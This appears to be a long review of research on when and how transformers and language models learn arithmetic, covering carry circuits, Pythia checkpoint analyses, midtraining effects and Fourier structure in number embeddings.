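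They then grouped the sums by what a given column requires. In the middle columns, the loss dropped first where the column received no carry, and a little later where it received one from the adjacent column. Where a carry had to pass through several columns, the loss stayed high and erratic. The network could add 45 + 55 but was unreliable on 445 + 555.

The trained network's three attention heads explain this failure. For each middle digit of the answer, one head handled the two digits in the same column, another handled the column one place to the right, and the third handled the column two places to the right. Disabling the first head raised the loss on carry-free sums from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The network couldn't use digits more than two columns to the right, so it couldn't handle longer chains of carries.

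Quirke and Barez suggest that the phases of their loss curves correspond to memorisation, discovery of an algorithm and cleanup, as in grokking. Memorisation seems unlikely, though, because the training data almost never repeated a sum. The curves show that the network learned to add digits before it learned to use carries. But Quirke and Barez identified the corresponding heads only after training, so their results don't show whether the heads formed before the loss fell or as it fell.

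Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, fixed the failure on long carry chains by using two or three layers and training on more of these rare cases. Of their 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. The accurate addition networks sorted columns into three kinds: those that carry, those that don't, and those whose digits add up to 9, which carry only if the column to their right does. In 358 + 642, the hundreds and tens columns are undecided until the network takes the units into account.

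### An under-trained and a fully trained network

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of an under-trained and a fully trained addition network. Their analysis uses the "carry potential" of a digit, which adds up the columns to its right as a decimal. For the hundreds digit of 358 + 642, the tens column contributes 9/10 and the units column 10/100, which makes 1.00. For 358 + 641, the total is 0.99. The carry into the hundreds digit is the whole-number part of this total, so it is 1 in the first sum and 0 in the second.

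If a network has only a noisy estimate of this quantity, it should make most of its errors when the true value is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-4B when it added three ten-digit numbers, and also in the under-trained addition network.

Wen and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the hidden states just before the output. In the under-trained network, the states formed a cluster for each answer digit, with intermediate states connecting the clusters of neighbouring digits. In the fully trained network, the clusters were more isolated. They suggest that networks pass through the continuous arrangement before reaching the separated one.

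Two snapshots can't show when the clusters separated, or whether this happened before the errors disappeared. The hidden states also come from the last stage before the output, where a network that predicts digits with high confidence will almost necessarily have well-separated clusters. The separation may therefore be little more than the gain in accuracy, measured one step earlier in the computation.

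### The procedure first, the small sums later

Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, measured internal changes at several checkpoints of a network that writes out its working. Their training texts follow GASING, an Indonesian method of teaching arithmetic that goes from left to right and corrects earlier digits when a carry turns up. For 358 + 642 it runs as follows:

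1. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer so far is 9.
2. 5 + 4 = 9. The answer so far is 99.
3. 8 + 2 = 10. Append a 0 and add 1 to the digit before it. That digit becomes 10, so the carry moves left again, and the answer is 1000.

The network writes these steps in Indonesian before it gives the final answer. It has already worked out the carries when it writes the answer's first digit, so no digits need to be reversed.

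Lumbantobing and Situngkir's network had 86 million weights. It trained on 90,000 problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers of up to three digits, less than 5% of the two million possible. They tested it on 10,000 others. Accuracy rose from under 10% to about 60% in the middle phase of training, between about steps 3,000 and 12,500, and ended above 80%.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir tested whether the network followed the procedure by blocking attention between parts of its written working. Step 3 above, for example, needs the running answer 99 but no longer needs the sum 3 + 6. They stopped the tokens of one step from attending to an earlier step that it needed, and measured how much the loss on those tokens rose. They then did the same with an earlier step that it didn't need, and subtracted the second increase from the first. A positive difference means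 that the network relies more on the steps that the procedure requires.

The difference was already positive before accuracy rose. At that stage, the network set out its steps correctly but often got the small calculations within them wrong. For instance, it might write 8 + 2 = 11 and then correctly carry the 1.

In the middle phase, the small calculations improved together with the final answers. Lumbantobing and Situngkir trained linear probes to predict the result digit of a small calculation from hidden states taken just before the network wrote the result. The probes became more accurate during this phase, mainly in the last layers. The logit margin also rose, meaning that when the model's output layer was applied directly to a hidden state, the correct digit's score increased relative to that of a competing digit.

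The same skill can thus have both an early signal and one that coincides with the rise in accuracy, because the network has to follow the procedure and also get the small calculations right. A measure of the procedure changes early because the procedure is in place before accuracy rises. The small calculations improve last, so a measure of them changes along with accuracy.

The simultaneous signals add less information than they seem to. The logit margin in the last layer measures how strongly the model's output favors the correct digit, so it has to rise when the small calculations improve. Higher margins in earlier layers would be more informative, but the increase was concentrated at the end of the network.

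The early signal is more interesting, although it may not be specific to arithmetic. The steps a network needs often contain digits it has to copy, and they may also be closer in the text than the steps it doesn't need. A network that had only learned to copy from the right part of recent text could therefore produce a positive difference. Lumbantobing and Situngkir also did not test whether the signal predicts when accuracy will rise, or whether it appears in networks that never learn to calculate. The signal is evidence that one part of the skill came first, but not yet that anyone could use it as a warning.

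The rise in the middle phase was fast, but it looks like the steepest part of a long improvement rather than a sudden gain. Accuracy rose fifty points in 9,500 steps, an average of about five points per thousand steps, and the step count quadrupled over that period. Lumbantobing and Situngkir don't give the total number of training steps, so the share of the run that the rise took up is unknown. The network learned addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, then division, so the overall accuracy curve, which combines all four, may be smoother than the curve for a single operation. Exact-match scoring makes the curve steeper, because one wrong small calculation usually makes the whole answer wrong.

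### Better written steps without more readable carries

Written steps can also become more useful without any visible change in the carries inside the model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, from the stages that follow training on general text. The first came after training on example answers, the second after training on preferences between answers, and the last after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

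Linear probes could read carries about equally well in the first and last checkpoints, but the written steps changed. When Dalton gave each checkpoint the others' steps to read before answering, all three did best with the last checkpoint's steps. The last checkpoint was also the only one whose accuracy improved significantly when it wrote out its steps. It gained 6.2 percentage points, though this was not significantly more than the first checkpoint's gain.

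Dalton then tried to change the carries inside the models. One experiment copied hidden states between pairs of sums that differed in a single carry. This should have changed one digit of the answer, but it never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. A method that learns which part of the hidden state to swap succeeded in 1.6% of cases in the first model and 12.5% in the last. The probes may therefore have been detecting information about carries that the models hardly use. If so, their steady accuracy can't rule out a change in how the models add.

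## Arithmetic in Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

The best-known claim about when models trained on general text learn arithmetic is that the larger Pythia models changed in some way after step 65,000. This claim is based on how accuracy varies with the frequency of numbers in the training text, and the evidence is weaker than the exact step suggests.

### The change reported after step 65,000

Biderman and colleagues released Pythia with an experiment on whether models do better with terms that appear often in their training text. They report a "phase change" after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training, when accuracy in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to correlate with how often the relevant terms had appeared. Smaller models largely lacked this correlation.

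The arithmetic prompts had the form "Q:What is 24 times 17? A:", with "plus" instead of "times" for addition. The first number ranged from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50, which makes 5,000 problems per operation. Each prompt contained 0, 4 or 16 solved examples. For each first number, Biderman and colleagues averaged accuracy over all 50 second numbers and compared it with how many times the first number had appeared in the model's training text up to that point. They used the models trained on the Pile without near-duplicates.

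An appendix gives figures for multiplication at six checkpoints. Each figure is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth, in percentage points:

| Step | 1B, 4 examples | 2.8B, none | 2.8B, 4 examples | 2.8B, 16 examples | 12B, none | 12B, 4 examples | 12B, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 5.4 | 13.2 | 11.6 |
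| 39,000 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 33.6 | 30.6 | 16.2 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| 65,000 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 34.4 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| 91,000 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 | 54.2 |
| 117,000 | 11.0 | 6.8 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 36.2 | 72.4 | 63.4 |
| 143,000 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 42.2 | 75.6 | 62.4 |

These figures don't fit a change at step 65,000 very well. When the prompt contained solved examples, both large models already had a gap of 29 to 38 points at step 39,000. Only one of the six columns for the large models (2.8B with 16 examples) has its biggest rise between steps 65,000 and 91,000. Biderman and colleagues write that the gap widens over the course of training, which describes the table better than "phase change" does. Their phase-change claim also covers trivia questions, so this table is only part of the evidence for it.

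These checkpoints also can't pinpoint the step at which a change happened. They are 26,000 steps apart, or about 55 billion tokens, so a change that first appears at step 91,000 could have happened at any point after step 65,000. Anyone could use the public checkpoints to repeat the test with much finer spacing.

The text without near-duplicates contains 207 billion tokens, so training began a second pass through it at about step 99,000. With solved examples, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's gap grew by 17 to 20 points between steps 91,000 and 117,000. The table can't show whether the repetition contributed to this growth.

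### What the frequency gap measures

The accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers doesn't measure overall accuracy. The gap is zero whether a model gets every problem wrong or every problem right, and it wouldn't change if accuracy on both groups jumped by 40 points at the same moment.

Accuracy on frequent numbers must be at least as large as the gap, so the 12-billion-parameter model, given four examples, got at least 13% of those problems right at step 13,000, 47% at step 65,000 and 76% at the end. By the same reasoning, its final accuracy on the rarest numbers was at most 24%. The model clearly learned to multiply common numbers during the run, but these limits don't show how suddenly it learned.

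The correlation also doesn't show that frequency causes accuracy. Numbers such as 1, 2 and 10 are easy to multiply by and presumably among the most frequent. If 1 is in the most frequent tenth, a model can get 50 of that group's 500 problems right by repeating the second number, which alone would produce a gap of 10 points. The 160-million-parameter model had a gap of about that size (6 to 14 points) when given no examples, although it could hardly multiply. A better test would compare numbers that are equally easy to multiply by but differ in frequency.

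Biderman and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so their experiment can't show whether anything changed internally. Billa later described the 2.8-billion-parameter model as improving abruptly at arithmetic near step 65,000, but found no change in effective rank there that was specific to arithmetic. The table above doesn't establish that accuracy improved abruptly at that step. Accuracy measurements at closely spaced checkpoints are needed before looking for a matching internal change.

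### Simple rules that accumulate in Pythia-6.9B

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did look inside a Pythia model at successive checkpoints. They first worked out how four finished models answer short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token. Most of their detailed results come from Llama3-8B, a model from Meta:

1. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the last position in the prompt.
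2. There, neurons in the feed-forward blocks of the middle and late layers respond to simple patterns in the problem. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even, when it has particular digits in particular places, or when the two numbers are equal.
3. Many of these neurons directly raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information to later layers instead.

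Nikankin and colleagues call these heuristic neurons, because each implements a rule of thumb that is too crude to give the answer alone. The model gets the answer by adding up their effects. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 130 to 160, another raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, and a third raises the scores of results that end in 8. The only number whose score all three raise is 158.

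To classify neurons, they compared the problems to which a rule applies with an equal number of problems on which the neuron had the strongest effect. The neuron counted as following the rule if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less, which supports the classification.

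Nikankin and colleagues then tracked Pythia-6.9B at 13 checkpoints, 10,000 steps apart, from step 23,000 to the end of training. The share of the final model's heuristic neurons that already followed their final rule increased gradually. At each checkpoint, neurons shared with the final model accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution to performance. Switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, while switching off randomly selected heuristic neurons reduced it much less. They conclude that the model builds up this method steadily rather than using it to replace an earlier one.

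However, they started at step 23,000 because it was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. Their analysis therefore begins after the main gain, so it can't show whether the heuristic neurons appeared before the gain or with it, or rule out that many of them appeared suddenly before step 23,000. Researchers could extend the analysis backwards using Pythia's public checkpoints from that earlier period.

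The gradual curve is also partly built into the measure, because the overlap with the final model has to reach 100% at the last checkpoint. If the model had the same number of heuristic neurons throughout but some kept changing roles, the overlap would still rise gradually. Counting all the heuristic neurons at each checkpoint, including those that don't survive to the end, would distinguish growth in their number from turnover.

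Pythia-6.9B is one of the sizes to which the step-65,000 claim applies, but it was already good at short sums and products by step 23,000, without any solved examples in the prompt. Nikankin and colleagues examined steps 63,000 and 73,000 and report no abrupt change between them.

### Arithmetic among other skills

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared when models learn arithmetic with when they learn other skills. They tested 91 short tasks on nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, including Pythia, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%. The models learned copying first, then simple operations on words and finding facts in a passage, with multi-step arithmetic near the end of the sequence.

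The models passed a fixed threshold on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This consistency disappeared when the threshold was instead a fraction of the model's own best score on the task. The shared order may therefore partly reflect how hard the tasks are, since a model that never does very well on a task will pass a fixed threshold late or not at all. Liu and colleagues set out to measure the order of the gains, not how sudden they were, and their checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, or about 9,500 steps in Pythia.

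Liu and colleagues also looked for a link between the learning curves and the models' internals. For each task, they computed a function vector, which is the average of hidden states or of selected attention heads' outputs at the position where the model starts its answer. Tasks with similar function vectors tended to have similar learning curves. The researchers used this similarity to predict the curves of tasks that combine simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its -ing form and then into capitals. The predictions accounted for 68–84% of the variation, depending on the model.

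This is useful evidence that related skills develop together, but it can't warn researchers of a gain in advance. The averages include only prompts that the model answers correctly, so researchers can't compute a task's vector until some model can do the task. Each prediction also uses the other tasks' measured curves over the same stretch of training.

### Guessing before comparing

To answer a question such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?", a model has to recall two quantities and compare them, though it needs no arithmetic. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied how models learn to answer such questions. They considered three strategies: choosing the name that appears more often in the training text, choosing by position in the question, and choosing the right answer. In this example,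 the first strategy would choose France because it is named more often, although Brazil has the larger area.

At each checkpoint, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from these three factors. They then removed one factor at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. A large drop in prediction quality indicates that the factor helps explain the choices at that point in training.

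The factors tended to dominate in a fixed order: frequency, then position, then the true values. Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text plus varying amounts of correct comparisons. The influence of frequency peaked at step 200 in every mixture, even with no comparisons added. With 0.01% comparisons or none, the models never learned the task. With 0.1%, the models began comparing correctly at around step 2,500 of 7,560, and with 1%, within the first 1,000 steps.

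The frequency phase does not reliably predict that a model will learn to compare, because it also appears in models that never learn. It seems to come from the text in general. When Chan and colleagues selected natural text in which all countries appeared about equally often, the phase became much weaker.

They found the same order in OLMo-2 models, which trained on natural text without added comparisons. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on that task rose from 60% after about 200 billion tokens to 73% after 400 billion and 82% after 700 billion. The rise was fast but hardly sudden, taking about a tenth of the main training stage. The 13-billion-parameter model was more erratic, scoring 62%, 72%, 62% and 68% at four successive checkpoints between 400 billion and a trillion tokens, so the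 timing of its gain depends heavily on the accuracy threshold.

Accuracy alone would not have shown that the model switched from relying on frequency to relying on position. Chan and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter model, after 84 billion tokens of training, which of two people was born more recently, listing each pair in both orders. For 72.5% of pairs, the model chose the person listed second both times. It was right both times for only 19.5%. Its overall accuracy was about 56%, close to chance.

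All of this evidence comes from the models' answers, as Chan and colleagues did not measure anything inside the models. They leave the mechanisms to future work, including whether the models represent how frequent a name is.

Frequency lost influence here and gained it in Biderman and colleagues' work on Pythia, but the results need not conflict because the two experiments measured different things. In the country questions, frequency can lead the model to a wrong answer. In the multiplication problems, the model was right more often when a number was common, as expected if it learns common numbers first. Even late in training, Chan and colleagues' small models were more accurate when the correct country was the more frequent one.

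### Gains that follow a change of data

Pythia's developers used one collection of text throughout each run. Many developers now change the text near the end, in a stage called midtraining, and add more mathematics and code. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report mathematics scores before and after this stage for two generations of the Allen Institute's models:

| Model | Tokens before midtraining | Score before | Tokens in midtraining | Score after |
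|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 12.7 | 50 billion | 40.4, 40.8 and 41.4 in three runs |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.5 trillion | 33.2 | 100 billion | 51.5, 51.6 and 51.9 in three runs |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 trillion | 23.5 | 100 billion | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 48.4 | 100 billion | 65.4 and 66.8 in two runs |

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gained 36 points in less than 2% of its training, which would look sudden on a graph of the whole run. Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights of the two 32-billion-parameter runs, which raised the score to 69.7.

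*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a later report on a related model, shows that the score is an average over three tests: GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems; GSM Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in such problems; and MATH, a set of competition problems. A model can improve on these tests by getting better at reading problems or setting out its steps, without getting any better at adding two numbers.

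The new text also contained general questions, instructions and worked reasoning, so the scores in the table don't isolate the effect of mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment, running midtraining for 100 billion tokens with different mixtures. The model scored 57.3 in mathematics with their final mixture, 60.8 with one weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning, and 27.5 with one that left those three out. The extra training alone therefore can't explain most of the gain, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of mathematics from that of code and reasoning.

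Leaked test questions are another possible explanation. Ettinger and colleagues searched the midtraining text for questions from their tests and removed the matches. The unfiltered text contained all of GSM8K, yet a model trained on it did slightly worse on GSM8K than one trained on the filtered text. They attribute this to differences in format between the leaked questions and the test.

Format alone can change a score greatly. In one trial, adding the special markers that chat systems use to separate turns lowered the model's GSM8K score from 49 to 0, mainly because the model started printing the markers and the scoring program could no longer read its answers. Text that teaches a model the expected format could presumably make its score jump upward.

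### Telling the two kinds of gain apart

A researcher who finds a sudden gain should first check what else changed at that point in training, such as the training text, the learning rate or the length of the passages. In midtraining, the learning rate usually falls towards zero while the model trains on new text, so a gain at that stage has at least two possible causes.

The most direct test is to train three branches from the last checkpoint before the change, all with the same learning-rate schedule. One branch keeps the old text, another gets the new text, and a third gets the new text without its mathematics. If only the branch with the full new text improves, the mathematics caused the gain. If the branch with the old text also improves, the new text wasn't necessary.

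*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a small experiment of this type. The developers trained a model on 1.2 trillion tokens, then continued from that checkpoint with four different text mixtures, for 10 billion tokens each. The mixture with the most mathematics raised GSM8K accuracy from 14% to 44%, the largest gain of the four. The four branches differed only in their text, so the text must account for the differences in their results. None of them continued with the original mixture, so the experiment can't show how much the model would have improved without the change.

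Researchers can also change when they introduce the new text. Suppose they add mathematics at step 20,000 in one run and at step 40,000 in another. If adding it causes the gain, the gain should come roughly 20,000 steps later in the second run. If the gain comes from slow progress on the original text, it should come at the same step in both runs. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) varied when a 150-million-parameter model received worked solutions, keeping their total amount the same. The later the solutions arrived, the higher the model's final loss on GSM8K answers. This compares the models only at the end of training, so it doesn't show when their gains occurred.

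When a gain begins can depend on the training text even if the makeup of that text stays constant. In the small models of Chan and colleagues, the proportion of comparisons in the text stayed the same throughout each run, yet the models began comparing correctly partway through. They began earlier in runs with a higher proportion of comparisons.

All Pythia models in a set train on the same text at the same step, so researchers can also check whether a particular passage might have caused a gain. If models of several sizes improved at exactly the same step, the text they had just trained on would be a plausible cause, and researchers could look it up. A particular passage would be a less likely cause if the models improved at different steps.

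Internal measurements need the same care, because new text and a falling learning rate can both alter hidden states throughout a model. Almost any measure may therefore shift when midtraining begins. To connect a shift with arithmetic, researchers would need to show that it is absent, or much smaller, in a branch trained the same way but without the mathematics.

Such experiments have become easier. In November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, a suite of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the suite includes 1,707 checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart, from both the main stage of training and midtraining. Researchers can resume training from any of them with different text. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so even a small laboratory could train several copies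 and vary when mathematical text is introduced.

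## Number representations in models trained on text: gradual growth

To add two numbers, a model must represent them in a form that its later layers can use. A model may represent numbers well long before it adds them correctly, so accuracy curves don't show when these representations develop. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's number representations during training on general text and found that they improved steadily, with no jump.

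### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

Fu and colleagues studied the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Meta's Llama 3 models. In every text-trained system they examined, the Fourier spectrum, summed over all embedding coordinates, had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The systems ranged from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and included non-transformer language models and older word embeddings such as GloVe.

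Fu and colleagues found spikes at the same periods without a model, in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write 50 and 200 more often than 53 and 207. A spike at period 10 may therefore reflect only that some last digits are more common than others.

A stricter test is whether a linear probe can use a number's embedding to predict its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. Fu and colleagues rescaled the probe's accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, which a guess gets right 10% of the time, so an accuracy of 55% gives a score of 50.

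This test is informative only because each number is a single token, so an untrained embedding doesn't encode the number's digits. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) instead trained transformers that read base-8 numbers one digit at a time. A probe could perfectly recover a number's remainder after division by 16 from an untrained network, because the last two digits determine it.

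### Why a spike isn't enough

Suppose we sort N numbers by their remainder after division by T and average the embeddings in each group. Write μᵣ for the average of the group with remainder r, μ for the overall average, and Φ for the total Fourier power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). Fu and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\Phi}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2$$

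Fourier power thus measures how far apart the group averages are. A probe has to classify individual numbers, so its accuracy also depends on how widely the numbers in each group scatter around their average.

Their theorem shows that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read the remainder. If Φ is zero, a linear probe can do no better than guess. But for some embeddings, no linear probe can do more than slightly better than guessing, however large Φ is.

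The necessity part holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe they fitted, but not for every linear classifier. For example, if 0, 2 and 4 lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and 1, 3 and 5 lie at 1, 1 and −2, then the even and odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2. A cut at 0 still classifies four of the six correctly as even or odd.

They also place numbers on a line to prove that a spike isn't sufficient. For numbers from 0 to 99 and period 10, each number's position is 10 times its last digit plus B times its tens digit.

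- With B = 0.1, the number 47 lies at 70.4, and all ten numbers ending in 7 lie between 70 and 70.9. Nine cuts separate the last digits perfectly.
- With B = 95, the number 47 lies at 450, between 46 at 440 and 48 at 460. The last digits run from 0 to 9 ten times over. A linear probe for ten classes can cut the line into at most ten pieces, so it gets at most 19 of the 100 numbers right.

The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because changing B moves all ten group averages by the same amount. But with B = 95, neighbouring periods have about as much power, so a plot wouldn't show a clear peak.

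A spectrum can have a clear peak at period 2 even when a number's position is a poor guide to whether it is even or odd. For example, 1,000 numbers could have random positions with a standard deviation of 10, with every even number then moved up by 1 and every odd number down by 1. The power at period 2 would be about eleven times the background, because it combines the shifts of all 1,000 numbers, but a cut at 0 would tell even from odd only about 54% of the time.

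### A transformer and an LSTM on the same text

Fu and colleagues trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. One was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. It had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but probes on its embeddings scored near 0 for every remainder. Probes on the transformer's embeddings scored 72 for the last digit when it was trained with the same optimiser as the LSTM, and 85 when it was trained with a newer optimiser called Muon.

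In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit also differed widely along the directions that carried the periodic signal. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts, so its embeddings may have recorded little more than how common each number is. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a vector instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's scores to 85 for even versus odd and 39 for the last digit.

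Fu and colleagues then changed what the transformer could learn from the text. The spikes hardly changed, but the probe scores did:

| Change during training | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible at a time | 77 |
| At most 64 tokens visible at a time | 72 |
| One number visible at a time | 45 |
| Two tokens visible at a time | 41 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 29 |
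| Every number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The random draws kept each number as common as before, so frequency alone is enough to produce the spikes. Whether remainders can be read from the representations depends on the words and other numbers around each number.

### Smooth curves

Fu and colleagues measured both quantities throughout the transformer's roughly 18,000 training steps. At periods 2, 5 and 10, Fourier power and probe accuracy rose together from the start, with no sudden change. The researchers contrast this with grokking and suggest that the growth is gradual because the model keeps training on new text instead of memorising a fixed set of examples.

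This is good evidence about the average embedding in one model. It doesn't show that each number's embedding improved smoothly, since a thousand embeddings that improved abruptly at different times would also give a smooth average. Fu and colleagues considered the model too small for a useful test of general mathematics, so they didn't track arithmetic skill during the same run.

### Models trained only on addition

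They also trained transformers of the same size only on addition, for 3 billion tokens, with two optimisers and two random starts for each optimiser.

With numbers of up to nine digits, accuracy on unseen sums rose smoothly to nearly 100%, and probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With numbers of up to three digits and totals no higher than 999, the results varied. There are only about 500,000 such sums, so the models saw each one about 1,000 times. With the optimiser AdamW, one of two random starts led to a jump in accuracy on unseen sums between about 1.5 and 2 billion tokens. The model from the other start never generalised and didn't fit all of its training sums. Probe accuracy stayed near chance in the three-digit models, apparently including the one that learned to add, so a model can add without its embeddings containing remainders that probes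 can read.

Fu and colleagues explain the difference in geometry by tokenisation. Long numbers are split into tokens of three digits, so 124,657 + 312,589 becomes two smaller sums:

1. 657 + 589 = 1,246. The last token of the answer is 246, and 1 carries over.
2. 124 + 312 + 1 = 437. The answer is 437,246.

The last token, 246, is the remainder when 1,246 is divided by 1,000. Because these models use the same vectors to represent input numbers and to score possible answers, learning such remainders shapes the embeddings. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 also become readable, because these numbers divide 1,000. When three-digit numbers add up to less than 1,000, the total doesn't wrap around, so these sums don't push the model towards these periods.

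A test with six-digit sums supports this. Readable remainders developed when each token held three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. But wrapping around can't be the whole explanation. Sums in base 16 also wrap around, yet training in base 16 produced no readable remainders, while training in base 15 made the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 readable. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, whereas 16 is a power of 2.

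Repetition is a more likely explanation than tokenisation for why one model learned suddenly and others smoothly. The three-digit models were trained on the same sums repeatedly, while the nine-digit models were rarely trained on the same long sum twice. Nanda and colleagues' small networks also showed a delay between memorising and generalising when trained on 700 repeated sums, but not when trained on fresh ones.

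### Does readable geometry make addition easier to learn?

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their text-trained models on sums of six and nine digits. One had trained on the original text and the other on text with randomly drawn numbers, so the second model's embeddings had the spikes but no readable remainders. The model trained on the original text learned addition much faster at both lengths.

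The result shows that spikes alone don't make a model quick to learn addition. It is weak evidence that readable remainders do, because the random numbers also removed other information from the text. A page about a dozen eggs might mention 12 in the original and 803 in the altered text. The second model had little chance to learn which numbers are large or which are consecutive, and any worked sums in its text were wrong. Any of these losses could have slowed its learning of addition.

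A fairer experiment would change the geometry and leave the text alone. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, did this by adding a second loss during training. They chose a target position for each number x on a helix, a curve that winds around while moving steadily in one direction:

$$F(x) = \Big[\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{T}\Big]_{T = 2, 5, 10, 100}\ \text{and}\ \tfrac{x}{100}$$

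For numbers up to 999, they added a period of 1,000 and rescaled the last coordinate. The second loss compares how similar the model's hidden states are for every pair of numbers with how similar the target positions are for the same pairs. It is low when these similarities match, so the model can rotate or resize the helix. As a control, they assigned the same positions to the wrong numbers.

The models were trained from scratch on web text in which addition made up 2% of the tokens, each with the learning rate that worked best for it. The table gives accuracy on unseen sums averaged over the whole run, so it reflects how fast each model learned as well as its final skill.

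| Parameters | Without the helix | With the helix |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 18% | 70% |
| 190 million | 29% | 79% |
| 505 million | 24% | 77% |

The shuffled helix gave no gain at 53 million parameters, the only size at which it was tested. With four times as much training, the 53-million-parameter model without the helix partly caught up, and the gap fell to 16.5 points. In the largest model trained from scratch, which had 1.07 billion parameters and 7% addition in its training text, the helix raised the average from 53% to 89%.

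In the experiments on larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 models at four sizes on 1,500 two-digit sums. The largest gain from the helix ranged from 7 to 28 points, depending on model size.

They also tested the distinction between spikes and readable remainders by imposing one without the other. These are the gains and losses in percentage points, compared with fine-tuning on sums alone:

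| Imposed geometry | 1B model at 42B tokens | 7B model at 42B tokens | 7B model at 84B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full helix | +29.5 | +10.8 | +9.9 |
| Separate tens and units digits | +10.0 | +3.6 | +2.8 |
| Readable remainders and tens digits, no set shape | +7.3 | +4.1 | +4.2 |
| Neither spikes nor readable remainders | −1.5 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| Spikes without readable remainders | −2.4 | −5.4 | −7.7 |

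This is much better evidence of cause than the comparison with altered text. But Hong and colleagues made the remainders unreadable by adding fixed noise to the helix, and having to place numbers at partly arbitrary positions may by itself slow a model's learning.

The helix seems to help mainly because the models read whole numbers as single tokens and have to learn that 47 is four tens and seven units. When Hong and colleagues split numbers into single digits, a small model learned to add about 6.6 times sooner without a helix, and imposing one then helped little. The right geometry also depends on the operation. When they fine-tuned a model on three operations at once, the helix improved addition and subtraction but lowered multiplication accuracy by 11 to 12 points in the earlier checkpoints.

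### When the helix helps

Timing mattered both in training from scratch and in fine-tuning. In one set of runs from scratch, Hong and colleagues switched the helix off after 40% of training and varied when they switched it on:

| Helix switched on at | Tokens needed to reach 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| First step | 126 million |
| 5% or 10% of training | 86 million |
| 20% of training | 112 million |

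Switching the helix on at the first step also damaged the model's general text prediction about eight times as much as switching it on at 5%. The helix was switched off at the same point in every run, so runs that started it later also had it for less time. The worse result at 20% may come from the later start or the shorter time, but too little time can't explain the poor result from starting at the first step.

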